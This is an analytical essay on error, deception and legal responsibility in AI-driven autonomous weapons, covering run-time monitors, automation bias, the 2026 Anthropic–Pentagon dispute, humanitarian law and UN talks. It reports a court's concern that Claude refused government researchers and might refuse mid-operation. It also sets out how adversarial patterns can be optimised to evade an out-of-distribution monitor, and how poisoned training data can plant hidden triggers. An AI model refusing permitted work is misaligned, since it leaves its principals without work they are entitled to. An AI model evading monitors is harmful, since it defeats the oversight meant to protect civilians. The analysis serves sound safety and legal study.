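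The quality of the check determines what happens after the fifth attack. If every engagement is wrong but inspectors recognise this only half the time, the force will make ten wrong engagements on average (*K* divided by the chance of detection) before it stops. A fixed limit on engagements for the whole operation avoids this problem.

A cap on engagements has to cover the whole group of weapons, because most loitering munitions can strike only once and a limit of one engagement per munition changes nothing. Caps are less suited to missile defence, since a ship facing 20 missiles cannot stop to inspect the results after five shots. An enemy can also use up a small cap with cheap decoys.

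### How a weapon can detect unfamiliar conditions

Limits set before launch don't help if fog rolls into the permitted area. A run-time monitor is software that checks during the mission whether the weapon is still working under the conditions its makers planned for. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the task with a car that recognises traffic signs. If the car was built for Europe, its monitor should catch a Chinese sign, which lies outside the car's operating envelope. It should also catch a rare European sign, which lies inside the envelope but which the car may fail to recognise because few training images showed it.

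One method uses the model's scores *z* before softmax turns them into probabilities. The monitor calculates

familiarity = log(sum of exp(*z_j*) over all labels *j*)

Softmax rated both objects in the earlier example 94% "missile", but the log of the sum of the exponentials of the scores is 5.1 for the first object (scores of 5, 2 and 1) and −4.9 for the second (scores of −5, −8 and −9). If nearly all the training images come out above 2, the monitor can flag the second object.

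Another method measures how far an input lies from the training data. For each measured feature *v_i*, such as brightness or contrast, the monitor compares the value with the training average *m_i* and the usual spread *s_i*:

distance² = sum of ((*v_i* − *m_i*) / *s_i*)² over all features *i*

A feature of an ordinary image adds about 1 to the sum. A snowy image might be four standard deviations brighter than average, so its brightness would add 16.

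Setting the alert level, like setting the confidence threshold, involves a trade-off, in this case between raising needless alerts and missing unfamiliar objects.

The weapon also needs a rule for what to do after an alert. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan the response in advance, including the immediate action and the later repair. A munition near a town can abort and fly to a safe place. If it has enough fuel, it can hold its fire and look again from another angle. It can also send the image to an operator, if the link works and the operator has time. If a ship's air defence holds its fire, a real missile may hit the ship.

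Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) point out in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that it can be hard to detect when a system has left its operating envelope. They suggest a safety margin around the expected conditions. For instance, if tests support using a system in visibility down to one kilometre, a commander might allow its use only when visibility is at least two kilometres.

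Monitors are much weaker against deception. A good decoy looks familiar because its builder copied a familiar target. A hidden trigger may look familiar because the enemy put it in the training data. Someone who computes an adversarial pattern can include the monitor in the calculation and look for the change *δ* that

maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) + *λ* × familiarity of (*x* + *δ*)

where *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to getting past the monitor. Crude disguises are easier to flag. A monitor might well have found the Marines' cardboard box unfamiliar, and so might one that saw a zebra-striped truck. But if the weapon responds by holding its fire, a disguise meant to hide a truck has still done its job.

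### Logs, incident reports and withdrawal

To find the cause of a wrong engagement, investigators need the images the weapon recorded, the scores it calculated, its software version, the position from each navigation aid and every command from an operator. A munition that explodes destroys its log, so it has to transmit the important parts before impact, which jamming can prevent. Hodge and colleagues also want systems to log any breach of their safety requirements in operation, because even a breach that hurts nobody undermines the case for considering them safe.

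Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them, and reports of the IFF failures on the Gettysburg did not. A force can rely less on individual judgement by setting a rule beforehand for when to withdraw a weapon. Suppose trials supported an error rate below 1%, and soldiers then report three wrong engagements in the first 50. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of three or more would be only about 1.4%. This is good reason to suspend the weapon while investigators look for a difference between the trials and the war. Unreported errors would strengthen the case for suspension.

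Suspending a weapon leaves soldiers without equipment they may need. When error reports point to one condition, commanders can ban use in that condition only. If every reported error happened in snow, for example, the weapon might stay in service in clear weather.

### How readily people follow advice

A person who approves each target could catch errors that the monitor misses. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, weakens this check. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

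Participants first practised on five unobscured images, with no time limit and feedback on each answer. In the ten harder rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and some or all of the aircraft's features were hidden. In about nine rounds out of ten, they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

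People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers, so if right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice contradicted the first answer about half the time. Assuming people rarely switched when the advice agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements, even though the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss.

But they couldn't have known this, and Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including those that corrected a mistake. The 23% therefore measures reliance on advice rather than error. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, which suggests that telling operators about a weapon's test record may hardly change how much they rely on it.

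Knowledge of AI made a larger difference. The estimated switching rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. Training operators might therefore help, though people who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in other ways too.

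The participants were ordinary adults who faced no consequences for mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn see no reason why soldiers would do this task differently, which is doubtful because soldiers train for it. But training can also teach people to trust the system, as it did with the Patriot crews in 2003. An older experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick comes closer to testing a human check. In a simulated flight task, some participants followed a computer's wrong recommendation even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

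ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* features an interview with Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. Its introduction describes the real danger as "generals over-trusting their dashboards".

### What an operator can verify

An operator who sees only a box on a screen marked "tank, 94%" has no evidence to check the machine's conclusion against. The operator can reject some reports on instinct, but will reject correct and incorrect ones at the same rate. The table applies this to the weapon in the 10,000-object example.

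| Operator | Correct reports approved | False reports approved | Share of approved reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Sees only the machine's label and rejects 20% | 7.6 | 80 | 9% |
| Checks the image and rejects 95% of false and 5% of correct reports | 9.0 | 5 | 64% |
| Checks in the same way, but only half of the reports | 9.3 | 52.5 | 15% |

The rejection rates are assumptions. The last two rows show how quickly inattention cancels the benefit of a good check.

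The camera image helps an operator catch only some errors. The operator will usually recognize a bus, even if a pattern computed to fool the software makes it report a launcher. But if false satellite signals have brought the weapon to the wrong fuel depot, the image shows a real fuel tank, and the operator needs a separate source to check the weapon's position. An outdated target record causes the same problem.

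Larwood and colleagues describe how some operators follow recommendations that they can't understand in time, while others learn to ignore the system altogether, even when it is right. The researchers suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. An operator who approves every report within two seconds is probably not checking any of them.

If an enemy jams the link to the operator, a weapon that needs approval for each target will not attack, but one that attacks unless the operator stops it will go ahead with no human check. An enemy who wants the second kind of weapon to hit a decoy beside a house therefore has a reason to jam the link. Requiring approval is safer for civilians, but it also lets an enemy protect real targets by jamming.

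### People also misidentify targets

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people make the same mistakes, and there is plenty of evidence for this. In Horowitz and Kahn's practice rounds, without time pressure, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft (53%), when guessing would have given 50%. Professionals do much better, but the Army analysts who outperformed Maven still got 16% of objects wrong. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

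A machine with a lower error rate than soldiers under the same conditions would save lives, and it would be unreasonable to demand that it never err. But deception can erase this advantage. Suppose people misjudge about 2% of objects and a machine misjudges about 1%. If slightly more than 1% of objects carry a disguise that always fools the machine but does not affect people, the machine is no longer more accurate. Deception can also favor the machine, as when a thermal sensor exposes a mannequin that would fool a soldier's eyes.

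### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, fell out over who decides whether AI is reliable enough to work without a human check. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and the company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

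On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partially autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that fully autonomous weapons needed oversight that did not yet exist, because they could not be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained troops. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

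In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, he spoke of a "basic unpredictability" in AI models that nobody had solved. Anthropic also said in its legal complaint, as reposted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Without trials, nobody can put an upper bound on the error rate, which is a good argument against relying on Claude in a weapon, though not evidence that it would perform badly.

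The Pentagon objected to a company setting limits on Claude's use, but it did not claim that Claude was ready to select targets alone. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said on the same day that it did not want to use AI for weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to AP's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways*. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, according to the court order. Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

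Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, argued that the level of autonomy should depend on the risk. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two of his examples. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and an operator may be unable to tell by eye what to hit. In the other, a laser shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are sleeping. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions for such cases, but he could not predict every use over the next 20 years.

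His examples are strong because few civilians are in space or directly above a base, which limits the harm from many errors. "All lawful uses" is much broader and could also include a munition that searches for vehicles near a town. The two sides also meant different things by reliability. Amodei was worried about a model that makes mistakes, while Michael wanted a supplier who would not "wig out in the middle".

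When Anthropic refused to give way, the government designated it a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The district court ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation. It noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

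The appeals court found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. The district court had given little weight to a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

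## Legal responsibility for errors and for deception

Only people and states can be held legally responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The GGE on LAWS rolling text, a December 2025 draft by the UN expert group, confirms that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to these weapons and imposes duties on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines".

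### What the law requires before an attack

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) defines the two best-known rules. Distinction requires warring parties to tell combatants from non-combatants and attack only combatants. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 57 adds a duty of precaution, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military and to keep civilian harm low.

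Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Many states are already legally obliged to conduct such reviews (Human Rights Watch, *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026). The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

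An attack on the wrong target does not automatically break these rules, because they concern what people expect and can feasibly do beforehand. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, notes that the law requires the best effort to spare civilians, not perfect weapons. A pilot can check a target until the bomb drops, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to do most of the checking before launch, so the user's knowledge of the weapon's error rate in that kind of environment matters a great deal.

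The weapon in the earlier example makes about 100 false reports for every 9.5 correct ones. A commander who knows this and sends it over a town cannot reasonably claim to be surprised by the false alarms, even though nobody could have predicted which tractors and buses would cause them. Lawyers can argue about whether such mistakes belong in the proportionality calculation or only under precautions, but either way the commander had a reason to choose a smaller area or another weapon.

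### UNIDIR's paradox

All autonomous systems fail, and Holland Michel argued that they fail in ways nobody can foresee. Spazian and colleagues describe the legal result as a "known unknowns" paradox. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for harm from a technical fault that nobody could have specifically anticipated. But if some failure is certain, that may itself be a basis for anticipating harm.

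The best support for excusing the user comes from criminal law. To convict a commander of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge regarding the harm to civilians, and knowing that machines sometimes fail falls far short of that standard. Soldiers fire artillery knowing that some shells will land in the wrong place, and the law does not treat every stray shell as a crime. Punishing users for a machine's errors would also make punishment depend on luck. Two commanders might take the same care with the same weapon, but only one sends it over a building whose radiators look like a group of people to its infrared sensor.

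The argument for holding people responsible is that they can guard against a failure without knowing its cause. A driver with worn brakes cannot know which pedestrian will step into the road, but is still at fault for driving. Similarly, a commander who sets no cap on engagements has taken a risk that would have been easy to reduce. Excusing every failure that nobody specifically foresaw would also give armies a reason to test less, since they would then foresee fewer failures.

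The paradox is less troubling for states than for individuals. Suppose a weapon makes one wrong engagement in 1,000. A commander who uses it once takes a 0.1% risk. A state that uses it 2,000 times has a chance of at least one wrong engagement of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

For the commander, a wrong engagement is a remote possibility, but for the state it is something to plan for.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. If that conduct broke a legal rule, the state may owe compensation even if no court identifies a guilty soldier. The claimant must still show a breach, such as a careless weapons review or a failure to verify the target. An individual, however, is criminally responsible only if that person had a guilty state of mind. If ten people were each slightly careless, the state may have broken the law although none of them committed a crime. Armed forces can still discipline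 them for negligence.

Autonomous weapons make this outcome more likely. According to Spazian and colleagues, the duty to prevent unintended harm does not necessarily rest with one person or organisation, and people make many critical decisions long before anyone activates the weapon. The causal link between a commander's order and its effects weakens as the machine determines more on its own. The causes of the Tornado shootdown extended well beyond the crew that fired. But Spazian and colleagues also warn that requiring users to understand and anticipate a very complex weapon may burden them with more responsibility than users of conventional weapons have.

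Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, holds that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. This claim is plausible for individuals, because it is hard to blame someone for an attack they could neither foresee nor stop. It is less convincing for states, which can be liable for deciding to use a weapon that nobody controls.

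### A bus instead of a tank

Deception adds a second party who might be responsible, because the deceiver can determine what a weapon hits. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to search a road for tanks, and the defender has computed a pattern that the munition's software misidentifies as a tank. The munition flies past a real tank and dives into a bus because the bus carries the pattern, killing 20 passengers.

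Writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Kwik asks whether the deception is itself an attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and a printed sheet is not violent. But cyber operations are not violent in themselves either, and as they have spread, lawyers have increasingly looked at an act's effects. On this view, a pattern can be an attack if it leads to death, injury or damage. Kwik argues that the answer should depend on what the defender intended and could foresee. The table applies his framework to the road.

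| What the defender is trying to do | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|
| Get the bus passengers killed | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Turn the munition against the army's own vehicles | Yes |
| Make the munition hit anything except the tank | If the defender could reasonably foresee the harm |
| Make the software err in any way at all | If the defender could reasonably foresee the harm |
| Only hide the tank | Usually not |

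The defender in the third row does not care whether the munition hits a bus, a barrel or a tree. The defender has little reason to expect deaths if the patterns hang in an empty field, but deaths are foreseeable if they hang along a road that buses use every ten minutes. Kwik would treat the deception in the second case as an attack.

If the deception counts as an attack, the defender has the duties of an attacker. The defender must verify that whatever the munition will hit is a lawful target, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take feasible precautions, such as uncovering the pattern only when the road is empty. Otherwise, the defender must still take constant care to spare civilians and may not trigger uncontrolled strikes in a crowded street, but does not have to weigh, for example, the lives of 20 passengers against saving one tank.

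Other experts would leave the attacker's duties with the army more often. The *Oslo Manual* of 2020, a non-binding statement of the law by an international group of experts, makes a hacker who takes control of a weapon responsible for its use. The same applies to someone who interferes with a weapon to direct it at chosen targets or to cause indiscriminate strikes. If the person foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate but does not intend it, the army remains the attacker. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, describes turning violence away without choosing where it lands as a "parry", which in his view does not make the defender an attacker.

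Kwik's stricter test has a practical advantage. The defender is better placed to protect the passengers because it knows where the pattern is, while the army may be unable to see it even in a photograph. But the test fits awkwardly with the treaty, which defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", because the people on the bus may be the defender's own citizens. Kwik's historical example raises the same difficulty. In the Second World War, the British, presumably to draw bombs away from military targets, sent Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods in Britain by mistake.

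Under the protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its own duties, so an enemy's deception does not by itself excuse the army. Kwik writes that the user must keep monitoring the weapon, step in if it endangers civilians and make it resistant to deception, but is responsible only for deceptions the user could foresee and identify. If the munition had already hit two oddly painted vans on the same road, the army should have stopped using it there. If the pattern was new and invisible to people, the army may have done nothing wrong. Both sides can be in breach at once if the defender endangered the bus and the army ignored the vans.

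Someone who poisons a training set cannot foresee when, where or even whether the army will use the finished weapon, so Kwik considers poisoning less likely to count as an attack. A hidden trigger is the most likely to count, because the enemy decides when and where to show it. The state fielding the weapon can carry out its Article 36 review in good faith and still approve a model with a well-hidden trigger, but it is much easier to argue that the state failed in its duty if its engineers recklessly used data from unsafe sources.

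### Ruses, perfidy and false civilians

Most of the deceptions in earlier sections, including the dummy tanks in Kosovo and the tyres on bombers, are lawful. The law of armed conflict permits ruses, which are acts that mislead an enemy without breaking that law's rules. Camouflage, decoys and false signals are standard examples.

Location can make the same ruse unlawful. A false radar transmitter in an empty field is an ordinary decoy, but a defender who puts it beside an inhabited house neglects the duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. Under Kwik's test, the defender might also be carrying out an attack. If the defender intended to get the residents killed, this would be a deliberate attack on civilians, which is a war crime.

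Perfidy, a separate violation, abuses the enemy's respect for the law by falsely claiming legal protection, for example when soldiers pose as civilians to get close and shoot. Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. Using an armed drone that broadcasts an airliner's identity to get past an air defence crew could fall under this rule.

It is less clear whether anyone can commit perfidy against software. Suppose soldiers wear a pattern that makes a weapon label them "Red Cross personnel", although people see ordinary uniforms. Kwik prefers to read the rule as protecting human trust, since a machine only executes its program. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if the false label leads a human operator to cancel the strike. He also distinguishes soldiers who choose the protected label from soldiers who only want to avoid the label "soldier"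 and do not know which label the software will give them instead.

On Kwik's reading, the same pattern could be perfidy against a supervised weapon but a lawful ruse against an autonomous one. Yet the reason for the ban on perfidy seems to apply to both. If soldiers often fake protected labels, armies will program their weapons to ignore those labels, and real medical staff will lose protection. Kwik acknowledges the alternative view, which treats the weapon as an extension of its user's will.

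Kwik is similarly cautious about patterns that make a weapon detect dozens of civilians on an empty roof and break off its attack. The law prohibits using civilians as human shields. His first instinct is that this trick is not shielding, because no real civilian is in danger, but he considers the opposite view reasonable.

### A person as the safeguard

Amoroso and colleagues conclude more broadly from these weaknesses that a person should stay involved in each targeting decision as a "fail-safe". Small changes to a picture have made image models classify a school bus as an ostrich, a mistake that no human operator would make. In the road example, an operator with a clear camera image would probably have saved the passengers.

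Amoroso and colleagues also see a problem for rules based on predictability. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. But a weapon can meet this standard in every test and abruptly fail it when an enemy deceives it, as Amoroso and colleagues point out. A strict reading of the recommendation would therefore cover almost any weapon with a trained recognition model. Under a more workable reading, the test would be whether the user can limit the effects of a deceived weapon, for instance by restricting its fuel, area and number of engagements.

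Human checks can also fail, as research on automation bias suggests, and an enemy can tamper with the information the operator sees. In one experiment, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The software still labelled it a truck, but its explanation for the label pointed only to the cloudy sky. An operator who relied on such explanations to catch errors could reject correct reports or, if the enemy is skilful, approve false ones. Amoroso and colleagues recognise that systems which only advise people are vulnerable to the same attacks.

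Their worries do not cover defensive systems that fire only at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome, whose speed protects the people below. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a reason to be more careful about this exception.

They support using a "glass box", an idea from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to prove afterwards that a person was in control. Each weapon would record how its operators took part in every engagement, and an international body could ask for the records if it had evidence of a violation. This would help investigators in cases like the bus, but armed forces would be reluctant to hand over records that reveal how their weapons recognise targets.

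### The expert group's text

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980 with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The expert group's December 2025 draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also lists measures that states "should" take:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
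- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use
- test it, including in realistic simulations of its operational environment
- review modifications that significantly affect how it identifies, selects or engages targets
- reduce automation bias and unintended bias in data

The draft is firmer on accountability. Under it, states "must" ensure that individuals can be held accountable and have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations of the law.

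An earlier version also called for effects that are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The December draft instead calls for users to be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects. Human Rights Watch wants the earlier wording restored. The difference matters because a user could anticipate that a weapon will hit the wrong vehicle one time in five, which would make it predictable but not reliable. Neither version sets a maximum error rate.

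On 4 September 2026 the convention's 128 member states agreed on a final set of elements, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, includes Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. France said the the text lacked legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical details of testing, and the practical side of accountability. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree when and how states should review modifications.

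The missing reviews of modifications matter for error because armies often retrain recognition models during a war. Article 36 already covers new weapons, but states can disagree about whether a retrained model counts as a new weapon. The elements are also not yet binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations, according to another automatic United Nations transcript.

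### Two more years without a mandate for a treaty

At the review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Experts may recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, but they have no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

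Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting such negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In August, Stop Killer Robots had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the expert group's text.

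The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a binding instrument that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts all others, Anews reports. Supporters of a treaty argue that it would bring legal clarity. Austria warned in September that many different national interpretations could undermine existing law.

Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions, that states should choose their own methods of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States wanted more work on how existing rules apply and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India favoured further discussion over immediate negotiations, warned against stigmatising new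 technology, and pointed out that states face different security situations.

The opponents are right that attacking civilians is already illegal whatever weapon an army uses, and that a treaty the main military powers refuse to join would have little effect on the weapons they build. But the general rules do not settle how much testing is enough, or whether a retrained model needs a new legal review. A treaty could settle both questions, and the French list includes both for the experts to consider. Neither that list nor the December draft covers who must weigh the lives of the bus passengers when a defender's pattern redirects a munition.
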